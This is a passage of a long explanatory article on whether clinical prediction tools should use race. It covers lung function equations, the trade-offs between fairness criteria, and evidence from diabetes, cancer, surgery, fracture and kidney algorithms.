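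Bridges proposes that doctors disclose their use of AI, which would make it easier for patients to ask questions. Patients seem to differ on whether they want this. Some interviewed by journalists did not want their doctor to mention AI, while those in a national survey wanted to know when it was involved in their care. But disclosure would not have helped Brenda much. Even if her doctor had told her that the software might reflect racial disparities, she could not have known whether her own score was too high or too low. Obermeyer's group needed the scores, costs, illnesses and race of thousands of patients to find that out in the real case.

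## What does a formula averaged across races assume about the causes of group differences?

The race-blind lung equations use only age, sex and height, so income or postcode cannot stand in for race as they could in the appointment software. The developers still had to decide what counts as normal, because Black people, on average, exhale less air than white people of the same age, sex and height. They averaged across racial groups, and Adibi and Sadatsafavi calculated what that average implies about why the groups differ.

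### What the test measures

The two spirometry volumes most relevant here are FEV1 (forced expiratory volume in one second), the air a patient blows out in the first second, and FVC (forced vital capacity), the air blown out in the whole breath. A low ratio of FEV1 to FVC points to narrowed airways, as in asthma or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD). The ratio differs little between racial groups, but the volumes differ more. In a US national health survey (NHANES) from 2007 to 2012, average FEV1 was 3.3 litres among white participants and 2.9 among Black participants, according to *Research race-specific reference values and lung function impairment, breathlessness and prognosis*. The Black participants were only about a centimetre shorter on average, and their younger age should have raised their volumes.

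A patient's score is either a percentage of the reference value, with 80% to 120% usually counting as normal, or a z-score, the number of standard deviations above or below it. The reference value estimates the volume a sick person would have if healthy, so nobody can check it in the patients who most need the test. Developers can check an equation on healthy volunteers, but an averaged equation will fail that check because it is not designed to match any one group.

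### From separate equations to one

Race adjustment of lung function became standard fairly recently. In 1974, Rossiter and Weill compared Black and white asbestos workers and proposed a 13.2% correction. A survey published in 1990 found that 53% of 181 laboratories in the United States and Canada still made no adjustment. The American Thoracic Society and its European counterpart began recommending race-specific equations in 2005.

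In 2012 the Global Lung Function Initiative (GLI), an international research group, published lung function equations that became the common standard. These equations, called GLI-2012, gave separate reference values for White, Black, Northeast Asian and Southeast Asian people, and an average of the four for everyone else. They counted Hispanic people as White.

The group's replacement, GLI-Global, reuses the same measurements from about 74,000 people. *Race and Ethnicity in Pulmonary Function Test Interpretation* (Bhakta, Bime and colleagues, 2023), the American Thoracic Society's official statement on the change, lists 57,395 White people, 8,255 Southeast Asian, 4,992 Northeast Asian and 3,545 Black, all African American. An ordinary regression on these data would mostly describe White people, so the developers weighted each person by the inverse of their group's share, making each group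 count for a quarter of the result. Each Black participant's measurements therefore count about 16 times as much as a White participant's.

The final equation does not use race as an input, but building it required race labels, and some of those labels are poor. At certain study sites, investigators assigned one category to every participant. Bhakta and colleagues call GLI-Global a "race composite" that is "not truly race agnostic".

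The developers also tested whether body shape could replace race. People of the same height can have longer or shorter trunks, and doctors had long used this to explain racial differences in lung volume. *A Race-neutral Approach to the Interpretation of Lung Function Measurements* (2023) reports that adding sitting height made predictions slightly more precise but did not explain the differences between groups.

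Suppose a patient's age and height give him a reference FEV1 of 3.8 litres under the White equation, 3.3 under the Black one and 3.61 under the averaged one, which is 62% of the way from the lower value to the higher. He exhales 2.9 litres in the first second. That is 76% of normal by the White reference, which puts him below the usual 80% cutoff. He is comfortably above the cutoff by the Black reference, at 88%, and almost exactly on it by the averaged reference.

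### Why the lung specialists changed

The Thoracic Society's 2021 workshop on race in lung testing ended without a consensus. After more discussion and five new studies, 30 of the 33 participants backed a single averaged equation. In their statement, they objected, as the wider movement does, that race is a poor guide to biology. They also argued that a lower standard for Black patients treats the effects of bad air or poor nutrition as normal, which may delay a diagnosis or keep a patient from treatment. The new studies had found that scores from a single equation matched patients' survival and symptoms at least as well as race-specific scores did.

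The three dissenters disagreed for different reasons. One thought patients would be worse off if they were not compared with people of their own group, and believed that ancestral climates had produced heritable differences in body proportions. Another worried about losing precision. The third agreed with dropping race-specific equations but objected to using race to build GLI-Global.

The majority was also cautious. Bhakta and colleagues warned that it was unknown how many people's results would cross a decision threshold, and they called for a review of how employers and insurers use the test.

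### What the average implies

GLI-Global's developers have described it as making no assumption about how much social conditions affect the lungs. Adibi and Sadatsafavi disagree. They begin by splitting each person's lung function into two parts:

measured volume = ideal volume − deficit from harmful exposures

The ideal volume is what the person would have had without harmful exposures such as polluted air or dangerous work. The average gap between Black and white people can then come from a difference in ideal volumes, a difference in deficits, or both. The share that comes from deficits is φ (the Greek letter phi):

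φ = (average Black deficit − average white deficit) / (average white volume − average Black volume)

If φ is 1, unequal exposure explains the whole gap. If φ is 0, it explains none of it. Nobody can observe ideal volumes, so nobody can read the true φ off a set of breathing tests. But one can work out which φ would make a given reference value correct:

implied φ = (reference used − Black reference) / (White reference − Black reference)

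For the invented patient, the averaged formula implies that φ is (3.61 − 3.30) / (3.80 − 3.30) = 0.62. If that is the true value, then 3.61 litres is the normal volume for a Black man of his age and height who has had the average white man's exposures.

To estimate where GLI-Global falls between the Black and White GLI-2012 reference values, Adibi and Sadatsafavi used NHANES data on 9,878 adults, 2,089 of them Black. They calculated every Black participant's z-score at a series of steps from the Black value to the White one. The scores came closest to those from GLI-Global at 62.1% of the way. Using percentages instead of z-scores gave 63.0%. The figure was 38.5% for Asian adults and 12.5% for people in the "other" category, which includes multiracial people.

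So using GLI-Global amounts to assuming that unequal exposure caused 62% of the Black–white gap in FEV1. Using the race-specific equations amounts to assuming 0%, and using the White equation for everyone would amount to assuming 100%. In 1974 Rossiter and Weill came close to stating the 0% assumption outright. They accepted that social or economic factors might have contributed to the difference, but wrote that "these factors may be unimportant".

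The 62% is a by-product of the weighting, not a figure chosen from evidence about lungs. If the data had contained only Black and White people, equal weights would have put the average about halfway between the two groups' reference values. The two Asian groups' values are, on average, closer to the White value than to the Black one, which pulls the overall average above halfway. Adding a group with lower volumes would pull it down without changing the causes of the Black–White gap.

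Bhakta and colleagues say that the averaged values do not represent the lung function of someone with ideal lung health, and they want doctors to interpret results near a threshold with caution. This suggests that the developers intended GLI-Global to describe a mixed population without making a claim about causes, so the calculation may read too much into it. But the implied share matters when a doctor calls a result abnormal, or an insurer raises a premium because of it, because they are then treating the reference value as the volume the patient ought to have.

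### How much of the gap comes from living conditions

In 2025, Adibi, Sadatsafavi and colleagues estimated that social determinants of health account for 26.3% of the FEV1 gap between Black and white adults in the US, and 6.6% of the gap between Asian and white adults. If 26.3% is right, the hypothetical patient's reference value should be about 3.43 litres, and his 2.9 litres is 85% of normal. GLI-Global would then overcorrect and label some healthy Black people as impaired.

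Neither figure is firm enough to settle that. The 62% describes an equation and depends on US racial categories and one US survey. The 26.3% comes from the same survey and an overlapping research team, and such estimates can count only measured conditions. Much of the damage to lungs happens early. Premature birth, a mother's smoking, childhood infections and polluted air all affect how lungs grow, and an adult's income or education captures little of this, so the 26.3% may well be too low. The remaining 73.7% includes every harmful exposure the researchers could not count, so it is not a measure of biology.

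Earlier estimates of how much socioeconomic factors explain vary widely. Bhakta and colleagues cite a systematic review in which these factors explained between 2% and 43% of the Black–white difference in FEV1. Two studies of earlier NHANES data estimated that poverty and education explained about 10%. In a study of South African bank workers, a measure combining income, rank, number of dependants, household fuel and home ownership explained as much of the variation in lung function as race did.

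Two meta-analyses of research among white people suggest that social disadvantage lowers FEV1 by about 0.4 litres in children and young adults, about as much as the raw gap between Black and white adults in NHANES. This makes it plausible that social disadvantage contributes substantially to the racial gap, but it doesn't show how much of the gap it causes, since many Black people are not poor and many white people are.

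Cooper and Stanojevic, who helped develop GLI-Global, attribute differences in lung function between populations to many exposures over the course of life (*Is lung function in a race against time?*, 2024). But if exposures explain the entire gap, their equation undercorrects, and the White reference value would be the better standard for a Black patient. Even that value would not represent perfect health, because White people in the data had harmful exposures too.

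### Why a race-blind equation gives scores that differ by race

Researchers on algorithmic fairness have precisely defined some of the ways a score can be fair. A score meets independence if it has the same distribution in every racial group. It meets sufficiency if people with the same score have the same risk on average, whatever their race, so a doctor who knows the score can't improve the prediction by also knowing the patient's race.

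Race-specific lung equations make scores independent of race by dividing each person's volume by the average for their group. A healthy Black man who exhales 3.3 litres and a healthy white man of the same age and height who exhales 3.8 litres both score 100%. If the averaged value of 3.61 litres is used for both, the Black man scores 91% and the white man 105%. Removing race from the reference value therefore makes scores differ by race, so "race-neutral" describes only the equation's inputs.

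A score cannot satisfy both independence and sufficiency when groups have different rates of illness or death. Suppose a score is either low or normal, and 30% of people with a low score and 10% of people with a normal score die within some period. If 20 in every 100 people score low, 6 of those 20 and 8 of the other 80 are expected to die, for a total of 14. Independence requires every group to have the same share of low scores, and sufficiency requires every group to have the same risk at each score. So if the score meets both criteria, every group must have 14 expected deaths per 100 people.

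If one group in fact has 20 deaths per 100, no formula can satisfy both independence and sufficiency. Perhaps 50 of its 100 members score low, which gives 15 + 5 = 20 deaths and breaks independence. Or its members may have the same scores as everyone else but die more often at a given score, which breaks sufficiency.

This is one case of what researchers call the impossibility theorem, which also covers a third criterion, separation. Separation requires equal error rates, meaning that people with the same outcome get similar scores whatever their race. The dispute over COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending, centered on the conflict between separation and sufficiency. Adibi and Sadatsafavi found that none of seven key medical society documents on revising race-based algorithms cited this work or discussed the criteria by name.

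Doctors had nevertheless been testing for sufficiency. In 2012 Burney and Hooper showed that a given FVC in litres was associated with the same risk of death in Black and white Americans. A race-specific equation gives a Black patient a better score than a white patient with the same volume and the same risk, so the same score no longer means the same risk. Several of the studies the Thoracic Society relied on made a similar comparison and supported a single equation.

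That evidence is weaker than it looks. Bhakta and colleagues point out that lung disease is not a major cause of the difference in death rates between Black and white Americans. A single equation lowers Black people's scores relative to white people's, so it will fit their higher death rate better even if lung disease contributes little to the difference.

Success at predicting death can't show that a reference value is right. Adibi and Sadatsafavi demonstrated this by testing a deliberately absurd equation that assigned everyone the same reference FEV1, whatever their age, sex, height or race. Among people with or at risk of lung disease, they measured how often each score ranked someone who died within ten years as worse off than someone who did not. The race-specific score did so 60.4% of the time, GLI-Global 64.0% and the absurd equation 78.7%. Lung volume falls with age and older people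 are more likely to die, so a score that ignores age predicts death well, but it would also class many healthy old people as ill.

Asthma is a closer test because it is a disease of the airways. *Comparison of Race-Neutral versus Race-Specific Spirometry Equations* (2025) covers 8,719 American children aged 5 to 12. At any given FEV1 score, Black and Hispanic children had more asthma diagnoses and emergency visits than white children. GLI-Global came closer to sufficiency in these children because it narrowed the differences in outcomes between groups, but it did not eliminate them.

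### Who crosses a threshold

Sufficiency suits a doctor, who wants a score to mean the same thing for every patient. But an employer who rejects applicants below a cut-off will reject a larger share of Black applicants if Black people score lower on average. Regulators required an adjustment for race in the 1978 US safety standard for cotton dust to protect against this kind of discrimination in hiring.

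Researchers used NHANES measurements and the thresholds that doctors, employers and government agencies apply to project the effects of a complete switch from GLI-2012 to GLI-Global in the United States. About 12.5 million people could gain, lose or change a finding of impaired breathing. The table gives the net change for Black and white Americans.

| Result or decision | Black Americans | White Americans |
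|---|---|---|
| Low lung volume without narrowed airways | 2.34 million more | 5.37 million fewer |
| Moderate to severe COPD | 428,000 more | 1.10 million fewer |
| Moderate to severe impairment rating, workers exposed to dust or fumes | 638,000 more | 938,000 fewer |
| Disqualified from firefighting | 754,000 more | 1.27 million fewer |
| Veterans' disability pay per year | $1.10 billion more | $0.52 billion less |

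In every row that counts people, more white people lose a classification than Black people gain one. Most of the debate has been about missed disease in Black patients, but the change may also lead doctors to miss disease in white patients. Nobody knows how many of the new findings among Black people are real disease, or how many of the lost findings among white people were false alarms. In data on 369,077 people, the old and new scores ranked patients almost equally well by their risk of symptoms, new disease and death. For most of these outcomes, GLI-Global flagged more of the Black participants who later had the outcome, but also more of those who did not.

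The firefighting figures overstate the effect on jobs because they cover all adults who have worked with dust or fumes, most of whom will never apply to a fire department. The proportional changes are more informative. Disqualifications nearly doubled among Black adults and fell by about a quarter among white adults.

The same lower score can help a person in one setting and harm him in another. Suppose the invented patient exhales 2.5 litres and his other results raise no concern. He is at 76% of normal by the Black reference and 69% by the averaged one. The cut-off for firefighters is 70%, so switching to the averaged reference would disqualify him from that job. If he were a veteran claiming for a lung condition, the switch would raise his disability rating from 10% to 30%. Bhakta and colleagues say nobody knows whether lower average volumes in Black people mean greater danger at work,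 so it is unclear whether the disqualification would protect him.

Lung cancer surgery presents a harder choice. Surgeons estimate how much lung function a patient will have left after the operation. In one of the statement's examples, a 60-year-old man would keep 31% of normal FEV1 by the Black equation and 28% by an averaged one. Below 30%, guidelines call for an exercise test before surgery, but surgeons may instead treat the result as a reason not to operate. Horsfall and colleagues cite a study that gave American surgeons hypothetical cases, in which race-neutral results cut referrals of Black patients for lung cancer surgery from 79% to 53%. Without surgery, some patients might avoid dangerous complications, but others might lose their best chance of a cure.

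The averaged equation was projected to have only a small effect on waits for lung transplants. Under the rules in force in 2020, it would have shortened the expected wait by an average of 4.3 days for Asian and Black candidates and lengthened it by 1.1 days for Hispanic and white candidates. The scoring system that replaced those rules no longer uses spirometry, although lung function still affects when doctors refer patients for a transplant.

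### Compensation and the law

Race adjustment has cost some workers money. In the 1990s the asbestos manufacturer Owens Corning tried to keep Black workers in Baltimore out of a class-action lawsuit by arguing, based on medical societies' guidelines, that they did not meet the race-specific criteria for impairment. *Reform and Remedy for Imprecision and Inequity* (Khazanchi, Stanojevic and colleagues, 2025) recounts that a Maryland judge ruled against the company in 1999. The Thoracic Society did not recommend a race-neutral equation until almost 25 years later.

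Most US states use some edition of the American Medical Association's guides to rate impairment in injured workers. The association's panel agreed in July 2024 to adopt GLI-Global, but a year later the change had not appeared in the published guides. Some state laws also require older editions. Programmes run by the Department of Veterans Affairs and the federal workplace safety agencies still required race-based equations in 2025. Until those rules change, a hospital can find a Black worker's lungs impaired while a compensation office using the older equation finds them normal.

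Some workers, mostly white, stand to lose pay when the rules change. Khazanchi and colleagues suggest accepting the old equations temporarily to avoid sudden cuts. They also question whether any reference equation is adequate for deciding pay, because breathing volumes are a poor guide to what a person can do at work. In early validation studies, estimates of exercise capacity from FEV1 differed from measured capacity by as much as 150%.

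## Does leaving race out make predictions worse, and for whom?

Unlike a lung reference equation, a prediction model can be tested on the patients it is meant for. When researchers compare predicted and actual rates separately for each racial group, race-blind models often predict rates that are too low for some groups and too high for others. Supporters of race-aware models see this as the main reason to keep race in the models.

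### The argument from accuracy

The economist Manski (2022), in *Patient-centered appraisal of race-free clinical risk assessment*, argues that race-free prediction "would harm patients of all races". He assumes a doctor wants to do the most good for each patient, after allowing for the harms and costs of treatment. Since she can't know who will fall ill, she groups patients by what she can observe, such as age and blood pressure, and chooses the care that suits each group's average risk. If she learns one more fact about each patient and it doesn't change the best treatment, she can ignore it and nobody is worse off. But if the fact separates people who need treatment from people who don't, she can treat only those who need it. So more information never makes her best available decision worse, provided her risk estimates are accurate.

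Manski treats race as one more such fact, and in his view it doesn't matter why the groups differ. The National Cancer Institute's breast cancer calculator asks whether a woman's mother or sister had the disease. Relatives share genes and often live in similar surroundings, and a doctor can use the answer without knowing how much each contributes. Vyas and colleagues wanted physicians to ask for a plausible causal mechanism before accepting a race adjustment, but Manski replies that prediction requires only a statistical association. Manski, Mullahy and Venkataramani (2023), in *Using Measures of Race to Make Clinical Predictions*, extended the model to a second period, in which prevention can address the systemic causes of disease, and reached the same basic conclusions.

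Manski therefore puts the burden of proof on those who would remove race. He thinks they must explain why doctors may use every other characteristic they observe but not race, and why the social benefit of omitting it is large enough to justify worse care.

### Diabetes screening

*Designing Equitable Algorithms* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2023) shows how a race-blind model can give the wrong advice. Early detection helps patients control type 2 diabetes, but testing takes time and money, so doctors aim to test only people with at least a moderate risk. Earlier research suggested that patients benefit from a test if their risk is above 1.5%. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues used a national survey of about 18,000 adults to build one model from age and BMI and another that added race and ethnicity. The race-blind model underestimated risk for Asian, Black and Hispanic patients and overestimated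 it for White patients.

The race-blind model gives a 40-year-old White patient with a BMI of 20.5 a 1.9% risk of diabetes, so the doctor orders a test. But only 1.3% of such patients have diabetes, and the race-aware model correctly advises against testing. The race-blind model gives a 30-year-old Asian patient with a BMI of 21.5 a risk of 1.15%, so the doctor doesn't order a test, although the true rate is close to 2%.

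*Reevaluating the Role of Race and Ethnicity in Diabetes Screening*, by Coots, Saghafian and colleagues (2023), offers a way to put a value on these mistakes. It sets the cost of a test at $100, including the patient's time, and the benefit of finding one case at 70 times as much:

net benefit of testing = risk × $7,000 − $100

Testing breaks even at a risk of 1/70, or about 1.4%. For the White patient, the net benefit is 0.013 × $7,000 − $100 = −$9, so he loses $9 by being tested. For the Asian patient, it is 0.02 × $7,000 − $100 = $40, which she loses by going untested. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues estimate that the race-blind model would leave nearly 14% of Asian patients untested who should expect to benefit, and send about 9% of White patients for a test they would be better off without.

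Some critics judge a formula by whether it recommends a test equally often in each group. In this survey, that rule would cause similar errors. The race-aware model estimates that 76% of White patients and 93% of Asian patients have a risk above 1.5%. To test the riskiest 85% of each group, doctors would have to lower the threshold to about 1% for White patients and raise it to about 2.5% for Asian patients. They would again turn away the Asian patient in the example, even though they would now know her risk was 2%.

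### Colorectal cancer recurrence

*Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence*, a 2023 study by Khor and colleagues, tested the effect of omitting race from predictions of recurrence. It covered 4,230 people who had surgery between 2008 and 2013 in Kaiser Permanente's Southern California health system. Within three years the cancer had returned in 9.5% of White patients, 12.5% of Asian, Hawaiian or Pacific Islander patients, 13.0% of Hispanic patients and 13.8% of Black patients. Doctors could use predictions of recurrence to decide how closely to monitor each patient. The researchers set the threshold for high risk at 5%, because missing a recurrence is far worse than ordering an unnecessary test.

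The table compares a race-blind model with one that included race. A missed recurrence is a cancer that returned in a patient who scored below 5%. A false alarm is a score of 5% or more in a patient whose cancer did not return.

| Group | Recurrences missed, race-blind | Recurrences missed, race-aware | False alarms, race-blind | False alarms, race-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 3.1% | 7.9% | 69.1% | 64.1% |
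| Black | 8.3% | 7.0% | 65.0% | 74.9% |
| Hispanic | 12.0% | 9.2% | 70.0% | 75.7% |
| Asian, Hawaiian or Pacific Islander | 10.0% | 1.6% | 64.4% | 81.9% |

The race-blind model missed recurrences almost four times as often in Hispanic patients as in White patients. Khor and colleagues conclude that simply omitting race could lead to inadequate follow-up for minority patients, and that including it made the model fairer on several measures.

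Most of that gain came from moving errors between groups. The rates and group sizes imply that the race-aware model caught about ten more recurrences among minority patients, missed about ten more among White patients, and raised roughly 65 more false alarms overall. On a measure that weighs caught recurrences against false alarms, the race-blind model did slightly better for the whole sample and for White and Black patients, while the race-aware model did better for Hispanic and Asian patients. For Hispanic patients, monitoring everyone closely would have scored better than either model. All these comparisons are uncertain because the smaller groups had few recurrences.

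The study also shows a limit of Manski's proof, which assumes accurate estimates. Khor and colleagues tried two further models that let the effect of every predictor vary by group. In theory these should have been at least as good, but they ranked patients less accurately in every group, and accuracy fell most for minority patients. The data included only 490 Asian, Hawaiian or Pacific Islander patients, too few to estimate so many separate effects.

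### Why heart surgeons kept race

In a letter to a congressional committee, the Society of Thoracic Surgeons (2020) defended the race term in its surgical risk calculators. The society collects data on 90–95% of US patients who have these operations. When its analysts removed race from some models, predictions for Black patients became substantially less accurate and underestimated their risk of certain complications. This remained true when the models included whether a patient qualified for both Medicare and Medicaid, a sign of low income. The society said it would be unethical for surgeons to use the race-blind figures when asking Black patients for consent, because the surgeons would knowingly understate the risk.

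It also uses the models to rate hospitals by comparing actual deaths with predicted deaths. Suppose a hospital operates on 1,000 Black patients and 24 die, the number an accurate model predicts. If a race-blind model predicts only 20 deaths, the hospital appears to have 20% more deaths than expected, and it could improve its rating by accepting fewer Black patients.

The society objected strongly to Vyas and colleagues' example of the low-risk bypass patient. The estimate for a Black patient is higher by less than one death per 1,000 operations, and the society could not imagine that difference dissuading any surgeon or patient. Surgeons first decide whether an operation is appropriate from symptoms and the state of the heart, and only then estimate the risk. The society said that even a difference between estimated risks of 10% and 12% would not steer a patient away from surgery.

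This reply is persuasive about low-risk patients, but it weakens the society's own argument about consent. If a difference this small would not change a patient's decision, leaving it out would not seriously mislead her either. The case for keeping race is stronger for hospital ratings, where small errors in the same direction add up over many patients.

### Why bone specialists disagree

FRAX, a calculator that doctors use in many countries, estimates a person's ten-year chance of breaking a hip, wrist, upper arm or spinal bone. US doctors commonly recommend drug treatment for women with moderately low bone density when that chance exceeds 20%. The American version lowers the estimate for Black, Asian and Hispanic women.

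Kanis, Harvey and colleagues (2024), in *Race-specific FRAX models are evidence-based and support equitable care*, defend the adjustment on behalf of the International Osteoporosis Foundation. They cite studies in which Black women had 70% fewer hip fractures than White women. Even at the same age, sex and bone density, Black Americans have about half the chance of a hip fracture that White Americans have. A 65-year-old White woman whose bone density is at the usual cut-off for osteoporosis has an 18% risk of a major fracture, while a Black woman of the same age and bone density has a 7.5% risk. A race-blind calculator would give both women the same figure, somewhere in between. Some Black, Asian and Hispanic women would then take drugs they didn't need, which can cause a rare type of thigh fracture, a particular danger for Asian patients. Some White women would miss treatment they did need.

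A 2024 report by *The American Society for Bone and Mineral Research Task Force* came to the opposite conclusion. Among 64,739 of the younger women in a large study, FRAX without a bone scan gave women who would have a major fracture a higher risk than women who would not 53% of the time for Black women and 57% for White and Hispanic women, barely better than chance. The task force recommended one model for the whole US population that uses clinical, behavioural and social factors instead of race. ASBMR's *Task Force Report Identifies Lack of Diversity* explained that the recommendation did not mean playing down race, which the society described as reflecting a mixture of social, political and environmental influences on health.

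Kanis and colleagues answer that any calculator ranks people of similar age poorly, because age is such a strong predictor. In another study, of people aged roughly 70 to 80, FRAX ranked Black and White participants about equally well.

The task force's finding is a good reason not to rely on FRAX for younger women of any race, but it does not show that removing race would help. Whether it would help depends on calibration, and the race-adjusted predictions were modestly too high by about the same proportion in each group. Hip fractures are hard to overlook, so under-recording probably doesn't explain the racial gap. Both sides want newer fracture data, but Kanis and colleagues have the better argument on accuracy. They say FRAX's developers would reluctantly drop race if the other main US societies in the field agreed with the task force.

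### How many decisions change

An inaccurate prediction harms a patient only if it changes what she or her doctor does. Coots and colleagues compared the advice that people in the diabetes survey would get from models with and without race. The first column of figures, from Chohlas-Wood and colleagues, shows how many people in each group the race-aware model places above the 1.5% threshold. The last column assumes that a test costs $100.

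| Group | Risk above 1.5% | Same advice with or without race | Average gain per person from including race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 93% | 84% | $7.70 |
| White | 76% | 93% | $1.60 |
| Hispanic | 90% | 96% | $0.05 |
| Black | 88% | 97% | $0.04 |

The race-blind model underestimates risk for Black and Hispanic patients, but most of them are so far above the threshold that they get the test anyway. Patients whose advice changes are usually close to the break-even risk, so they gain or lose little. Manski is right that leaving race out makes every group worse off in this example, but the average harm to Black and Hispanic patients is about five cents per patient.

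Coots, Saghafian and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Considering the Value of Race and Ethnicity*, found the same pattern in three other diseases. They measured net benefit, after subtracting the cost of intervening, in units equal to the value of treating or screening one person who has or will develop the disease.

| Disease and decision | Threshold | Same decision with or without race | Net benefit per 10,000 people, race-blind | Extra from including race |
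|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease: prescribe a statin | 7.5% | 98% | 388 | 2.0 |
| Breast cancer: prescribe a preventive drug | 1.67% | 97% | 11 | 0.49 |
| Lung cancer: offer a CT scan | 2.0% | 95% | 158 | 1.76 |

No racial group gained more than 17 units per 10,000 people. Even an average gain of 2 units per 10,000 comes to 20,000 units across 100 million adults. The estimates assume that the race-aware models are accurate and that treatment helps everyone equally. If some groups benefit more from early treatment, including race could be worth more than estimated.

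The researchers created their race-blind predictions by averaging the race-aware ones, so a race-blind model built from new data might do better. The PREVENT equations for cardiovascular risk, which omit race, may be an example. Their developers used data on more than 6 million adults, according to Healio (2023), and report that the equations are suitably calibrated for Black adults. In their review of the dispute, Coots and colleagues cite a projection that switching to PREVENT would make about 17 million fewer Americans eligible for statins or blood pressure drugs, and would affect a larger share of Black adults than White adults. But the older race-aware equations had overestimated risk for every racial group, partly because smoking and medical care had changed, so some of those 17 million people probably did not need the drugs.

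Replacing race with other predictors can change the advice for many patients. UTICalc, a calculator for urinary infections in feverish toddlers, recommends inserting a catheter to collect urine if the risk is 2% or more. In 2022, its developers replaced race with two other predictors, the length of the fever and any previous infection. Anderson, Shaikh and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models*, found that the new version changed the recommendation for 34 of 112 Black children and 43 of 180 other children. Most of the changes for Black children were towards a catheter, while most of those for other children were away from one. The new version detected infections at more similar rates in the two groups, but the expected benefit to patients was almost the same as with the old version. The researchers based the value of each outcome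 on what an insurer or family might pay, which may not fully reflect a toddler's pain or a parent's worry.

### When there is not enough to go round

In diabetes screening, doctors can set the threshold where the benefit of a test equals its cost, because they can test everyone who would gain. When a treatment is scarce, capacity sets the threshold instead. If there were only enough tests for the riskiest half of American adults, the cut-off would be a risk of about 6%, at which a test is worth 0.06 × $7,000 − $100 = $320 to the patient. A wrong ranking near the cut-off would then cost someone hundreds of dollars instead of a few. Coots and colleagues estimate that including race would improve the outcome for minority patients by about ten times as much in this case as when tests are not limited.

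They found a similar effect for heart disease. If only the riskiest 25% of people could have statins, including race would add about 80 units of net benefit per 10,000 Black patients, on top of 533 from the race-blind model, by moving higher-risk Black patients ahead of lower-risk White, Hispanic and Asian ones. During the COVID-19 pandemic, many states used race when allocating scarce treatments, on the principle that people at equal risk should have equal priority.

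A race term can lower minority patients' priority for care. In the American Heart Association's heart failure score, it lowers Black patients' estimated risk, and hospitals may use that score to decide who gets limited specialist care. Mistakes also matter more in a formula used to ration care, whether they raise or lower a patient's priority, so developers need stronger evidence that the racial difference is real.

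The same kidney equation helps doctors choose drug doses and helps decide who can join the transplant list. An accurate estimate is best for each patient when a doctor is choosing a dose, but helping one patient get a transplant can hurt another. A small average error may do little harm in dosing but add years to someone's wait for a transplant.

### When the pattern comes from unequal care

Manski's argument holds only if the model predicts the outcome that matters to the patient. If a model has label bias, for example because it learns only from diagnosed cases, including race can make its errors worse. Coots and colleagues therefore caution that their results might not apply to such tools. Manski also cites advice from Obermeyer and others to look first at what a model predicts, and to consider including race only if that target is right.

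An accurate prediction can still be a poor guide to care. If clinicians at a hospital are quicker to operate on Black women, a Black woman's chance of a vaginal birth there is lower, and she might want to know that. But the useful response would be to change how the hospital manages labour, or to let her give birth elsewhere. A cut-off that sends her to surgery harms her because of the hospital's own practice. Manski assumes that doctors use predictions only to do what is best for each patient, but a hospital with a fixed cut-off does not.

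The health economist Basu (2023) offers a rule for telling these cases apart in *Including race in clinical algorithms can both reduce and increase health inequities*. He starts from equality of opportunity, the principle that people should not be worse off because of circumstances they can't control, though differences due to their free choices may be acceptable. He assumes that race is a social category that stands in for such circumstances, and he runs simulations with complete and incomplete data on them. He concludes that race belongs in tools that detect a condition a patient already has, and in predictions of future outcomes that doctors use to compensate for disadvantage, such as identifying kidney patients at high risk of early death so that they can get help. But including race can widen disparities when predictions are used to direct a benefit to those expected to do best with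 it, such as giving kidneys to the people likely to live longest after a transplant.

By this rule, a hospital that allowed labour only for women with a high predicted chance of success should not have used race. Rating surgeons is a harder case. If Black patients die more often partly because hospitals treat them worse, a race term raises the expected number of deaths, so a hospital that treats them worse can still get an average rating. Healthcare Economist, summarising Basu's paper, notes that the federal Medicare agency has largely left race out when it pays providers based on their results. But the surgeons' fear that race-blind ratings would discourage hospitals from taking Black patients is reasonable. A partial answer is to show each hospital its results for Black and White patients separately, which the Society of Thoracic Surgeons said it would do.

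Accurate risk estimates also leave much of the problem unsolved. Black women in the United States develop breast cancer less often than White women but have a 40% higher death rate from it, and better estimates of who will get the disease do little to change what happens after diagnosis.

### Crude categories and belief in biological race

In Undark, an internist describes seeing "Black, White, or other?" on the computer screen at the end of a half-hour visit and, like many doctors, having to guess or ask. A woman of North African descent who needs heart surgery does not fit easily into any of those categories. *Algorithmic bias in surgical risk prediction models*, a 2026 review, describes a study of 112,077 patients in which models met a fairness test for Black patients but failed it for the "Other" group. That group may have included people whose race hospitals had recorded wrongly.

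Kanis and colleagues reply that a predictor can be inaccurate and still useful. People understate how much alcohol they drink, but their answers still predict fractures because they understate it fairly consistently. This defence depends on clinics recording race as the developers did, so it is weaker if patients chose their own category in the original data and a receptionist now chooses it. It is also of little use for people of mixed ancestry. Khor and colleagues left multiracial patients out of their analysis because there were too few, and the US version of FRAX has no separate figures for them or for American Indians.

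Fracture risk also varies by place. Black Americans have a much higher risk than Black people in Africa, and recent immigrants to Sweden have far fewer hip fractures than people born there. A race multiplier describes one population at one time, so developers need to update it and should not use it in another country.

A more basic objection is that using race in medicine encourages people to believe in it. In The EDU Ledger's *A New Paper Defends the Use of Race in Medicine*, David Jones, who co-wrote the 2020 article with Vyas, said that using race this way "provides a precedent for people to think that race is real". Manski acknowledged in the same article that racial categories miss a lot, and he and Mullahy said that medicine should need them only until researchers can measure environments and genes better. Manski also argues that patients' fear of misuse is understandable but should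 not stop efforts to improve prediction. He knows of no research on how many Americans object to the use of race in risk estimates, or how many would accept it for a large enough benefit to their health.

Coots and colleagues take the objection more seriously where the gains are small. They write that if using race reduces trust in medicine, the clinical benefit in diabetes screening may not justify it. By their figures, including race is worth an average of $1.50 per person, and an adult with a 6% risk, about the middle of the range in the survey, loses $320 by skipping a test. Nobody has measured whether the question about race deters people from screening, but if it led one such adult in 200 to avoid it, the average loss would be $1.60, which would cancel the gain.

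## What happened to patients after the kidney equation changed?

Projections like these assume that doctors act on the number a formula gives them. Several years of records now show to what extent doctors did so with the kidney equation, and what patients gained or lost.

In late 2021 laboratories began reporting eGFR using the refitted, race-blind equation. In July 2022 the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the rules for sharing donated organs in the United States, stopped transplant programmes from using race-adjusted results. In January 2023 it began requiring programmes to search old records for Black candidates whom the multiplier had held back and credit them with the lost waiting time. The clearest gains came after this last step, which directly moved people up the waiting list.

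### New results, same referrals

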